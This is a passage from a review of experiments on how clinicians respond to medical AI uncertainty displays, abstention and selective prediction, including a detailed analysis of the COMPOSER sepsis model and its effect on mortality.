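The pharmacists rated their trust after every check. When the AI correctly rejected a bottle, trust rose among those who saw only checkboxes and fell among those who saw the histogram. One pharmacist reported being "even less trusting" when the bars had several colours. Yet the histogram group caught more of the misfilled bottles, perhaps because the colours made them look again. Another pharmacist said that knowing there was uncertainty was enough to make them slow down.

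The extra rejections of correct bottles are harder to explain, because most of them came when the histogram was solid green. Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram made pharmacists more cautious in general by reminding them that the AI could be wrong. Even so, by the end of the experiment, pharmacists with the histogram reported more trust in the AI than those without it. The difference in average trust over the whole experiment was small enough to be due to chance.

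### Probabilities on breast scans

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 American health professionals, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The participants first worked alone, then with a real model's answers, and then with its probability for each of the three options. In the last two stages, the display also marked where the tumour might be. Each stage had ten images, and the model was right about 81% of the time. The researchers counted a confidence score as high if the top probability was at least 90%.

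According to the paper's abstract, high scores substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance, but the detailed results give less support for this. High scores raised trust by 0.10 points on a five-point scale compared with advice that had no score, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). Low scores had clearer effects. They reduced trust by 0.16 points and agreement with the model by 0.19 points, and participants took longer to decide.

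The claim of over-reliance is based on a fall in diagnostic accuracy, but the figures for that fall probably contain an error. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high scores (p = 0.02, statistically significant) and by 8.7 points with low scores (p = 0.68, not significant). For both results to be right, the second estimate would have to be about 30 times less precise than the first, but for trust, agreement and time, the estimates for high and low scores were about equally precise.

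Most likely, someone swapped either the two effects or the two p-values. If so, the significant fall was 8.7 points, but it could have occurred in either group of images. A fall on images with low scores would be unsurprising, because those images are probably harder, but a fall on images with high scores would be worrying. Rezaeian and colleagues did not separate cases the model got right from those it got wrong, so their results cannot resolve the question.

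### Uncertainty scores and heatmaps

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, showed five medical experts nine microscope images of blood cells, each with a real model's classification and an uncertainty score. Six of the classifications were wrong, and the experts agreed with the wrong classification in 12 of their 30 responses to those images.

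Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone do not prevent over-reliance. However, the experiment had no comparison condition without scores, in which the experts might have agreed even more often. Three of the six wrong classifications also had low uncertainty scores, and the paper does not report how many of the 12 agreements were on those three images. If all 12 were, the experts used the scores sensibly and were misled, but if the agreements were spread evenly across the six images, the experts largely ignored the scores.

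The experts then saw which parts of the image contributed most to the uncertainty. The method finds these parts by rebuilding the image from the network's internal numbers and giving more weight to errors in the areas that matter most for the classification. This explanation tended to raise the experts' confidence in correct classifications and lower it in wrong ones with high uncertainty scores. For wrong classifications with low scores, the effect was mixed. In four responses, an expert became more confident in a wrong classification because the highlighted features matched the expert's own doubts.

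This kind of explanation can also show a clinician what information to look for. In a lung cancer example from the same paper, about half of the uncertainty came from the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this said that a yes or no was not enough without knowing how much the patient smoked.

A heatmap can show a model's uncertainty at each point on a scan. Duan, Wang and colleagues tested such heatmaps with nine physicians, from residents to senior specialists, in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026). A real model outlined the infected area on spinal MRI scans, and the researchers used Monte Carlo dropout to estimate its uncertainty. Each physician reviewed 30 scans, half with only the outline and half with both the outline and a heatmap.

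The heatmap raised average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and shortened the review, with the largest benefit for residents. But the researchers deliberately included ten scans with poor outlines, and more trust in those would be a bad result. The averages combine good and poor outlines, so they do not show whether trust rose only for the good ones. The physicians also rated the outlines instead of correcting them, so the experiment did not test whether the heatmap would improve a surgical plan.

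The heatmap itself seems to have been reasonably accurate. Uncertainty was closely related to the error rate across the scans. The outline was clearly wrong in only five cases, and the heatmap marked the faulty region in four of them.

### Lists of possible diagnoses

*Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 62 cardiologists read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The group that received a set of suggested diagnoses for each ECG made better diagnoses than the group that received a single suggestion.

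The benefit, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), was 0.53 for complex cases and 0.67 for cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.53 means that the average cardiologist given sets of answers did better on complex cases than about 70% of those given single answers. Short written explanations of the advice improved accuracy further, with a d of 0.62.

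These are the largest gains in accuracy in any of the experiments with clinicians, but the researchers staged the advice instead of taking it from a working model. The experiment therefore shows how cardiologists respond to sets, not how useful a real model's sets would be. The sets may also have helped for a reason unrelated to uncertainty, since a list of three diagnoses is more likely than a single diagnosis to include the right one.

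As *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out, a set indicates that several answers are consistent with the information, but there is no single best way for a doctor to use it. Suppose a dermatologist thinks a lesion has a 60% chance of being a keratosis, 30% a mole and 10% a melanoma. The software then displays the set "melanoma or mole", with a 90% guarantee.

The dermatologist could rule out keratosis completely, which raises the chance of melanoma to 25%, or keep a 10% chance that the set is wrong, which puts melanoma at 22.5%. The dermatologist could also treat the two listed diagnoses as equally likely, which gives 50%, or 45% after allowing for the chance that the set is wrong. The guarantee holds only on average, so the dermatologist can't use it to tell which of these is right for this patient. A list of probabilities would avoid some of this ambiguity if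 the model is well calibrated.

### Experiments with lay people

Experiments with people who are not clinicians can be much larger, which makes it easier to separate the effects of right and wrong advice. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from a search engine based on a language model, and half of those answers were wrong. Participants could check the linked sources or search the internet themselves.

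Some participants saw only plain answers. For the others, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). The table shows the estimated share of questions that participants answered correctly.

| What participants saw | AI answer right | AI answer wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
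| Plain answers | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| General hedges on half | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges on half | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges clearly affected overall accuracy, while the effect of general hedges could be due to chance. Participants who saw no AI answers still did best on questions the AI got wrong.

The researchers assigned the hedges at random rather than taking them from a model, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. Hedges probably helped by making people check. When the AI hedged in the first person, participants did their own internet search for 34% of answers, up from 23%, and used the AI's answer 57% of the time, down from 73%. A clinician who has to decide immediately may have no time to check.

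Random hedging helped here because half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants' accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower when a right answer had a general hedge than when it had none, and about 15 points higher when a wrong answer had one, which gives a small net gain. If people responded in the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, random general hedges would lower their accuracy by about 9 points, and first-person hedges would lower it by about 2.5 points.

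The wording also affected how people explained the uncertainty. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed it to the AI's limits, compared with 7% of those who saw general hedges. General hedges more often led people to think that the question was hard or the evidence conflicting. This resembles the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so software that can separate the two might use different wording for each. First-person hedges also reduced people's willingness to use the system again, while general hedges did not.

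In a skin cancer screening task, Cao and colleagues found that showing people well-calibrated uncertainty was not enough to produce appropriate reliance on the model's advice. Participants adjusted their reliance better when the uncertainty was also presented as a frequency (a count such as "3 of 10 similar cases" instead of "30%"). This format also reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to accept advice that supports what one already thinks. But how much participants relied on the advice still depended on their first decision. The researchers attribute this to the seriousness of missing a cancer.

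The display closest to an epistemic uncertainty flag comes from *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021). The researchers used Mahalanobis distance and a related method to measure how unfamiliar an image, sound or movement recording was to a diagnostic model, then converted the result into a confidence score. Participants trusted results with high scores and disregarded the rest. This shows that people can understand and act on such a score. Whether they should depends on how often the model is wrong about unfamiliar cases, and in some of the intensive care tests it predicted those cases well.

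### Why more caution may not mean better judgement

Several of these displays made people less willing to accept advice, but people can become less willing without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose a doctor receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The doctor makes the correct decision by accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one. The table compares two hypothetical displays against having no display.

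| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80 |
| Display that makes the doctor more cautious | 60 of 80 | 7 of 20 | 73 |
| Display that helps the doctor spot errors | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 86 |

The first display leads to more mistakes than no display, because the doctor rejects 12 more right recommendations and only five more wrong ones. A researcher who measured only trust, or only the response to wrong advice, would still think both displays were useful, because both reduce how much advice the doctor accepts and cut acceptance of wrong advice by about half.

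Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, separates the two effects. Its measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the example, d′ is 1.0 without a display and 1.1 with the display that makes the doctor more cautious, so the doctor's discrimination barely changes. It rises to 1.8 with the display that helps the doctor spot errors.

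The same calculation can be done for the pharmacists, across all their checks. Those with only checkboxes followed 97.2% of the right advice and 19.3% of the wrong advice, for a d′ of 2.8. Those with the histogram followed 94.6% and 14.1%, for a d′ of 2.7. By this rough measure, the histogram made the pharmacists more cautious but no better at recognising wrong advice. Those who saw it still let fewer misfilled bottles through, which may matter more than the total number of errors. With 15 people in each group, a modest change in discrimination in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

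A display can help people tell right advice from wrong only if it looks different for each. The histogram often showed more certainty for wrong advice than for right advice, and the random hedges were unrelated to whether the advice was right. A better uncertainty estimate would fix this problem.

An accurate uncertainty estimate will not help if clinicians are no better than the model at the uncertain cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people also struggled with cases where the AI had low confidence, so their decisions did not improve. Clinicians may do better on some tasks, as they did in Farzaneh and colleagues' study of chest X-rays.

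According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, Rechkemmer and Yin found that people's acceptance of advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the confidence stated with it. The pharmacists learned after every check whether the bottle was correct, so they could quickly find out how far to rely on the histogram. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out, and so has much less opportunity to learn what a confidence score of 70% means in practice.

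### Choosing a form of display

No experiment has compared all these displays on the same task, so differences between tasks could explain many of the differences in results. The table gives the main evidence for each display.

| Form of display | Participants | Source of the uncertainty | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram (Lester and colleagues) | 30 pharmacists | Real model | Fewer misfilled bottles accepted, more correct ones rejected |
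| Probabilities (Rezaeian and colleagues) | 28 health professionals | Real model | Low scores reduced trust and agreement |
| Uncertainty score (Wang and colleagues) | 5 medical experts | Real model | Agreed with wrong advice in 12 of 30 responses |
| Heatmap (Duan and colleagues) | 9 physicians | Real model | More trust and faster review |
| Set of diagnoses (Folgado and colleagues) | 62 cardiologists | Staged | More accurate diagnoses |
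| Hedged wording (Kim, Liao and colleagues) | 404 lay people | Assigned at random | Less agreement with wrong answers |

Numbers and histograms give the most detail but require some knowledge of statistics. One pharmacist thought the histogram would be "a little bit too much" for some colleagues, though another was sceptical at first and came to trust it after seeing more examples. Frequencies may make the same numbers easier to use, but the evidence for this comes from lay people. Words are easier still, but they are vague, and a small change in phrasing can alter their effect.

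Sets, heatmaps and explanations give the clinician something specific to check, such as another diagnosis or part of a scan, whereas a score of 70% is only a reason to be somewhat careful. This may be why sets produced the clearest improvement, though that result still needs testing with sets from a real model.

Showing clinicians more detail does not always help. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies of explanations or uncertainty displays. In 38, the explanation or display made the advice easier to understand or improved diagnoses, but 22 studies, including some of those 38, found that some formats increased mental effort or led to over-reliance. Studies that trained people to use the AI and interpret its explanations and uncertainty tended to report better diagnoses and more appropriate reliance, especially among novices.

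A yes-or-no flag might be easier to act on than a number, as it was for the AI agent in Hauke and colleagues' simulation. None of the clinician experiments in the table compared the two. A disadvantage of a flag is that it looks the same whether the model's uncertainty is just over the threshold or far above it.

The timing of advice may also affect trust. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 pharmacists did the same kind of bottle check with advice that was either visible from the start or appeared only when the AI disagreed with their decision. When the AI wrongly challenged a correct decision, trust fell by about two points more on a 100-point scale than when the same kind of wrong advice was visible from the start. The experiment did not vary the display of uncertainty, but a flag that interrupts clinicians after they have decided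 could lose their trust in the same way if most of its alarms are false.

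## An experiment that hides unreliable recommendations from clinicians

In the experiments that displayed uncertainty, clinicians still saw the model's advice and could follow it when it was wrong. Selective prediction hides doubtful advice. Researchers who simulate this usually assume that clinicians then decide as they would have without any software. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption in a preregistered experiment with 259 American clinicians, most of them hospital physicians.

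### Nine patients and three possible diseases

The researchers prepared 45 cases from the records of real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot exchange enough oxygen and carbon dioxide. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or something else. At least four physicians reviewed each patient's record, and their average rating served as the correct answer.

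Each clinician worked through nine cases in an online survey, rating how likely each disease was and choosing treatments. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see a real model's score from 0 to 100 for each disease. The other 134 saw the same scores, but with the unreliable ones replaced by a notice that the model deferred to the clinician. Three of these six cases had at least one unreliable score.

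With three diseases per patient, the model made 135 predictions. The researchers hid 28 of them, which averaged 10% accuracy, and always showed the other 107, which averaged 91%. They picked the 28 by comparing the model's output with the correct answers, which a hospital cannot do for a new patient. They used no uncertainty method, so the experiment measures only how clinicians respond when a model abstains.

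This selection was far better than any detector in the tests described earlier. The two averages imply that it caught about 72% of the model's errors and hid only about 3% of its correct predictions. The flag in the earlier example of 1,000 patients catches 70% of errors but also flags 20% of correct predictions. On these 135 predictions, that flag would hide about 24 wrong ones and 20 right ones, so nearly half of the hidden predictions would be correct.

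### Similar accuracy with different errors

According to the paper's abstract, clinicians working alone were right 66% of the time on the 28 unreliable predictions (95% confidence interval 56% to 75%). Their accuracy fell to 56% (46% to 66%) when they saw the predictions and was 64% (54% to 73%) when the software hid them. Hiding the unreliable predictions therefore prevented most of the drop in accuracy. But with those predictions hidden, clinicians missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than they had without AI.

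Those two increases are relative. In absolute terms, missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% of the diseases that were present, and missed treatments from 31% to 42%. The table gives detailed results for the 28 unreliable predictions, with 95% intervals in brackets. These results come from a revised version of the paper, whose accuracy figures differ slightly from the abstract's.

| | No AI | Unreliable predictions shown | Unreliable predictions hidden |
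|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67) | 62% (47–74) |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| False diagnoses | 28% (14–47) | 44% (25–65) | 21% (10–39) |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Missed treatments | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

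Missed treatments and missed diagnoses both rose under selective prediction, but only the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. The evidence that clinicians undertreat is therefore stronger than the evidence that they underdiagnose.

Signal detection theory helps to show what changed. Here d′ measures how well clinicians distinguish diseases that are present from those that are absent. A second measure, the criterion, shows how reluctant they are to say that a disease is present. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment that compared four ways of presenting AI assistance with no assistance, defines it as

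c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)],

where the hit rate is the share of present diseases that people identify and the false alarm rate is the share of absent ones that they wrongly report. A higher c means more reluctance.

With the predictions hidden, clinicians were about as good at recognising disease as they were without AI (d′ was about 0.9 in both cases), but they were less willing to diagnose it (c rose from 0.15 to 0.35). They became worse at telling who needed treatment, with d′ falling from 0.7 to 0.4, because they missed more patients who needed it without giving fewer unnecessary treatments. These values are rough because they are calculated from the averages in the table, which have wide intervals.

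*OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical AI models, cites the experiment as evidence that deferral "does not remove error but relocates it". That describes the diagnoses fairly well when deferral is compared with using no AI, but hiding the bad predictions did remove errors compared with showing them.

Clinicians also made good use of the predictions that remained visible. On those 107, treatment decisions were 76% accurate without AI, 81% for the group that saw every prediction and 83% for the group with some predictions hidden. Brown and colleagues had worried that clinicians might ignore advice that appeared only sometimes, but the study found no sign of this. Across all 135 predictions, average accuracy works out at 73% without AI, 75% with everything shown and 77% with the unreliable predictions hidden.

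It is less clear whether clinicians missed more treatments in total. On the visible predictions, missed treatments fell from 15% to 11%, a change that could be due to chance. If disease was equally common among the hidden and visible predictions, the total would fall, because the small fall applies to 107 visible predictions and the larger rise to only 28 hidden ones. The total would rise if disease was at least 1.4 times as common among the hidden predictions.

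### Possible reasons for the missed treatments

Clinicians may have read the notice as weak evidence that the patient did not have the condition. Many medical alerts appear only when something is wrong, so doctors have learned to be reassured when no alert appears. The researchers tried to prevent this reading by requiring participants to pass a check before continuing. The correct answer was that the model might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that participants should assess it themselves. People can pass such a check and still be influenced by the notice later. False diagnoses fell, which fits this explanation because clinicians who read the notice this way will make fewer diagnoses, both correct and incorrect, but the fall was not statistically significant.

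Studies of mammography software have found a similar response when the software flags nothing. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) asked 152 non-experts to look for cancers in 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained one. In two of the four experiments, a message appeared only when the software suspected cancer. Participants missed more cancers when no message appeared. Earlier studies they review found that people miss more cancers when software fails to mark them than when working without software.

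However, in Patterson and Kunar's experiments it was reasonable to be less suspicious when no message appeared, because only 10 of the 190 mammograms without a message contained a cancer (5%), compared with 20 of the 110 with a message (18%). In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the notice explicitly gave no indication of whether the patient had the disease. If clinicians took it as a negative finding, they were applying a habit that makes sense with other software.

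Jabbour and colleagues also suggest availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. Suppose the screen shows a score of 85 for heart failure and a notice that the model defers on pneumonia. The doctor may settle on heart failure and give pneumonia too little thought. The 23 patients with hidden predictions had 28 hidden scores and 41 visible ones, and at least 21 of them had a visible score for another disease. The experiment therefore cannot show what happens when the software displays no scores at all for a patient.

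Bondi and colleagues asked people only one question about each wildlife photograph, with no other prediction to distract them. Telling people that the model had deferred improved their accuracy. The contrast between the two experiments fits the availability explanation, but it is weak evidence because they differed in many other ways.

Inexperience with clinical decision support tools might also have contributed. Among the 181 clinicians who reported never having used one, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% with predictions hidden, compared with a rise from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. The experienced group was older and included more men and more physicians, and the researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance. Using an ordinary tool is also different from using one that abstains. Length of training made little difference, since missed treatments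 rose by 10 percentage points among physician assistants and nurse practitioners and by 11 among physicians.

Every clinician did the three unaided cases first, and nobody did all nine without AI. On the 28 unreliable predictions, missed treatments were about 10 points higher in the later cases, whether the software showed the predictions or hid them. Tiredness, or simply having a decision tool on the screen, could also explain part of that rise. Missed treatments did not rise on the other 107 predictions, which is evidence against tiredness, but clinicians had mostly correct advice on those. A third group working without AI throughout would have shown whether missed treatments rise in later cases even without the tool.

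Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the model abstained (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they worked without AI (1.17). This may have made them concentrate harder, as Bondi and colleagues suspected of their own participants, but they still missed treatments.

### How equal accuracy can mean worse care

Accuracy weights a missed disease and a false diagnosis equally, but in acute respiratory failure a missed disease is usually worse. Untreated pneumonia can kill a patient within days, while an unnecessary course of antibiotics usually does much less harm.

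The table illustrates the effect by applying the study's diagnostic error rates to 200 hypothetical judgements, half of them for patients with the disease. In the last row, each missed diagnosis counts as three times as harmful as a false positive.

| | No AI | Unreliable predictions shown | Unreliable predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed diagnoses | 39 | 44 | 46 |
| False diagnoses | 28 | 44 | 21 |
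| All errors | 67 | 88 | 67 |
| Weighted harm | 145 | 176 | 159 |

Clinicians make 67 errors both without AI and with the predictions hidden, so their accuracy is the same. But when missed diagnoses are weighted as three times as harmful as false ones, hiding the predictions results in about 10% more harm than using no AI. If those weights were reversed, it would result in about 11% less. A hospital therefore has to decide which error is worse before it can tell whether hiding predictions helps, and the answer may differ between diseases.

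For treatment decisions, on these averages, clinicians who saw an abstention did worse than clinicians without AI however one weighs the errors, because they missed more treatments and did not choose fewer unnecessary ones. They still did better than clinicians who saw the wrong predictions, unless a missed treatment is more than 14 times as harmful as an unnecessary one. That figure depends on a difference of one percentage point in missed treatments, which is far too small to rely on.

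### When to hide and when to show

Whether it is better to hide or show doubtful predictions depends on how many are wrong. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, seeing mostly right predictions raised diagnostic accuracy by 6 points compared with no AI, while seeing mostly wrong ones lowered it by 9 points compared with hiding them. If these effects applied elsewhere, showing doubtful predictions would do more good than harm as long as fewer than about 40% of them were wrong.

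Bondi and colleagues' results give a similar threshold. Seeing a correct prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points, and seeing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7, so the two effects cancel out when 37% of the predictions are wrong. Wrong predictions had more influence partly because people already tended to agree with the right ones. People also relied more on the model when they were unsure of their own answer.

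In the example of 1,000 patients, only 28% of the flagged predictions are wrong, which is below both thresholds, so a hospital with that flag might do better to show them. With the less accurate respiratory model, about 55% of the predictions flagged by the same method would be wrong, and hiding them would be the better choice. This comparison does not account for the difference in harm between the two kinds of error.

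Jabbour and colleagues did not test the compromise of showing a prediction with a warning, but Bondi and colleagues did. Judging from their averages, people were right about 59% of the time when they saw both the prediction and a notice that the model had deferred, which is about the same as when they saw neither and about three percentage points lower than when they saw only the notice. However, half of the predictions were wrong, which favours hiding them. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their results to hold for every task or level of expertise.

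Abstaining can also change how people respond to the advice a system does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 lay people to make eight financial decisions. For some participants, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two decisions, chosen at random. Everyone received good advice on the last two decisions. Among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, 53.3% accepted that advice if the AI had abstained earlier, compared with 38.2% if it had always given advice. Among the others, 68.1% accepted it after abstentions, compared with 73.4% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

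Self-rated experts who always received advice became less willing to accept it as the experiment went on, and abstention seems mainly to have prevented this decline. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with one's own judgement, but they estimate that reduced effort accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point difference. The participants who always received advice also got two recommendations to switch to another good option, even if their first choice was already good, which may have made the AI seem less useful.

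If doctors respond like the self-rated experts, a system that sometimes abstains could keep their attention longer. All the advice in the financial experiment was correct, so accepting more of it could not hurt. But doctors who become more receptive to a real model would also accept more of the errors its flag misses.

### Wording and workflow

Jabbour and colleagues suggest training clinicians to keep considering the diseases on which a model abstains. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that strong warnings about mammography software's errors reduced false alarms, but reduced missed cancers only when cancers were unrealistically common. General warnings may therefore do little to prevent missed diagnoses, which abstention seems to increase.

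A more specific notice, such as "Pneumonia has not been assessed. Decide separately whether to treat it," might work better because it would be harder to mistake for a negative finding than a statement that the model defers. No experiment has compared such wordings for abstentions, but other changes of wording affect how many cancers people miss. Patterson and Kunar's participants missed the fewest when the software gave a definite "Cancer Present" message and otherwise showed nothing. They over-relied on the software more when every image had a message, including "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" where it had found nothing. An abstention notice should therefore avoid any phrase that sounds like a finding.

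If visible scores for other diseases distract clinicians, the software could hide all three scores whenever one is unreliable. The 23 patients with a hidden score also had 41 visible ones, and clinicians' treatment decisions were about 7 percentage points more accurate with such scores than without AI. Hiding these 41 scores would therefore lose about three correct decisions. It would gain about two if accuracy on the 28 predictions already hidden rose from 55% to the 62% clinicians achieved without AI. Hiding all three scores could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough missed treatments.

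Software could also display nothing until the clinician has recorded a judgement about each disease. An abstention could then not affect that first judgement, and a clinician who later wanted to withdraw a planned treatment would have to do so deliberately. Patterson and Kunar note that readers in the laboratory detected cancers best when they searched the mammogram before turning on the software. Participants in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment also answered before they saw the advice or the abstention, but the experiment did not compare this order with any other.

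Showing the software's output only when clinicians request it is riskier. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who could choose whether to see the software's marks missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, though their false alarm rate was lower, at 17% compared with 30%. A button that reveals a hidden prediction might similarly lead to more missed treatments, which abstention already seems to increase.

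## Hospital systems that decline to give a prediction

Jabbour and colleagues chose which predictions to hide by checking them against the correct answers, but software in real use has only the patient's data. COMPOSER predicts sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health have used it since December 2022. When a patient's data differ too much from those of past patients, COMPOSER marks the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score.

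### How COMPOSER withholds a score

Every hour, COMPOSER takes in a patient's vital signs, blood test results and a few other details. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes three modules that process these data in turn.

The first module gives less weight to old measurements. The weight is

2 × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α²t/24))],

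where t is the number of hours since the measurement and α is a number that the model learns separately for each type of measurement. A new measurement has a weight of 1. If α is 1, a day-old measurement has a weight of 0.54 and a two-day-old one has 0.24. A small network then compresses the weighted values into 40 numbers.

The developers did not want the model to learn directly from how often staff take measurements. This frequency depends on local routines and on how ill staff already think the patient is, so a model that relied on it might fail at another hospital.

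The second module compares the 40 numbers with two stored collections of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each collection, it calculates what share of the examples are at least as unusual as the new patient. If the share is 5% or less for both collections, the case is indeterminate. For example, if 30 of 1,000 septic examples (3%) and 200 of 1,000 non-septic examples (20%) are at least as unusual as the patient, the patient fits the non-septic collection and gets a score. This is a form of conformal prediction, used here to test whether a patient is typical rather than to list possible diagnoses.

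The third module is a network that turns the 40 numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1. A score above a fixed threshold triggers an alert.

The second module comes closer to measuring epistemic uncertainty than a confidence score does, but other factors, such as missing data, also affect it. The developers selected which past patients to store by how much data was missing and how large the model's error was, rather than at random. They chose the cut-offs that gave the best results, with more emphasis on catching sepsis than on avoiding false alarms. The module therefore labels a patient indeterminate when the patient does not resemble the selected examples, possibly because the blood tests are not back yet. In that case, training the model on more patients might not help, though more data about that patient would.

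The module may also miss some unusual patients because of how it measures similarity. It uses the angle between two patients' lists of 40 numbers and ignores the lists' overall size. If an extreme measurement made all 40 numbers ten times larger, the module would rate the patient exactly as typical as before.

### Tests on stored records

Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested COMPOSER on the records of 515,720 patients from UC San Diego and Emory University Hospital. Of more than 6 million hourly checks, about 20% of those for non-septic patients and 8% of those for septic patients were indeterminate. The rates were higher in intensive care than in emergency departments.

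| Unit | Indeterminate, non-septic | Indeterminate, septic |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

If the stored examples were a random sample, the test would reject at most about 5% of checks on similar patients from the same hospital. The actual rates are much higher, including for patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. This suggests that many rejections happen because the examples were chosen strictly, not because the patients were unfamiliar.

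The rate is lower for septic patients partly by design, because the developers could adjust the two collections separately. Abstentions are also often temporary, since the system may have more data at the next hourly check. In a typical group of patients, the system abstained at every check in the period when a warning would have counted for only 1.1% of those with sepsis.

Shashikumar and colleagues report that marking cases as indeterminate cut false alarms by 77% to 85% compared with baseline models. In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 4.3 false alarms per 100 patient-hours and an ordinary neural network raised 29.6. In San Diego's, COMPOSER raised 2.9 and a commercial sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, raised 13.2. The ordinary network lacked both COMPOSER's first module and its second, so the Emory comparison does not show how much of the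 reduction came from abstaining.

The exact size of the reduction is also doubtful. The paper reports that 23% of the ordinary network's alarms at Emory were correct, and 24% of COMPOSER's. With 29.6 false alarms per 100 patient-hours, that would mean about nine correct alarms in the same period, but only three of every 100 hours counted as septic. Either one of the figures is wrong or they are based on different ways of counting alarms.

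Even with abstention, only about a fifth of COMPOSER's alarms in the San Diego emergency department were correct. Some of the false alarms may still have been useful, because about half involved patients with a related problem, such as a suspected infection without organ damage or the need for a ventilator.

The researchers admit that it is "not readily obvious" how users should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. They suggest separating out cases with a lot of missing data, for which the software could recommend more blood tests. A hospital could also track the weekly rate of indeterminate cases and update the model when that rate rises.

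Showing staff every indeterminate result would create a lot of work. In a 20-bed emergency department where 15% of hourly checks were indeterminate, they would get about three notices an hour, compared with about one false alarm an hour at the rate in the study. Most of the notices would concern patients without sepsis.

### Deaths before and after the alert

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when COMPOSER went live. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score was above the threshold, an alert gave the main reasons for the score. The nurse could reply that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. There were about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses chose to notify a doctor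 for about 55% of them and closed only about 6% without replying.

The study covered 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 from the 23 months before the alert and 1,152 from the five months after. In the later period, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model based on the earlier months predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alert, with a 95% interval from 9.8% to 13.0%. The difference of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to 22 lives saved. Staff also completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments and tests more often, for 53.4% of patients compared with a predicted 48.4%.

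More than half of the estimated reduction in deaths depends on the prediction. Actual mortality before the alert was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points, or about nine patients, which could easily be due to chance. Predicted mortality was higher because the model adjusted for the season and for patients' characteristics. The later period ran from December to April, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. The adjustment is reasonable, but the model's data included only two earlier winters, both during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model accounted for patients' COVID-19 infections but not for other pandemic effects, such as staff shortages.

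The result is also only just outside the interval, as about four more deaths in the later period would have put mortality inside it. Treatment improved at both hospitals, but only the one that serves many poorer patients had a statistically significant fall in deaths.

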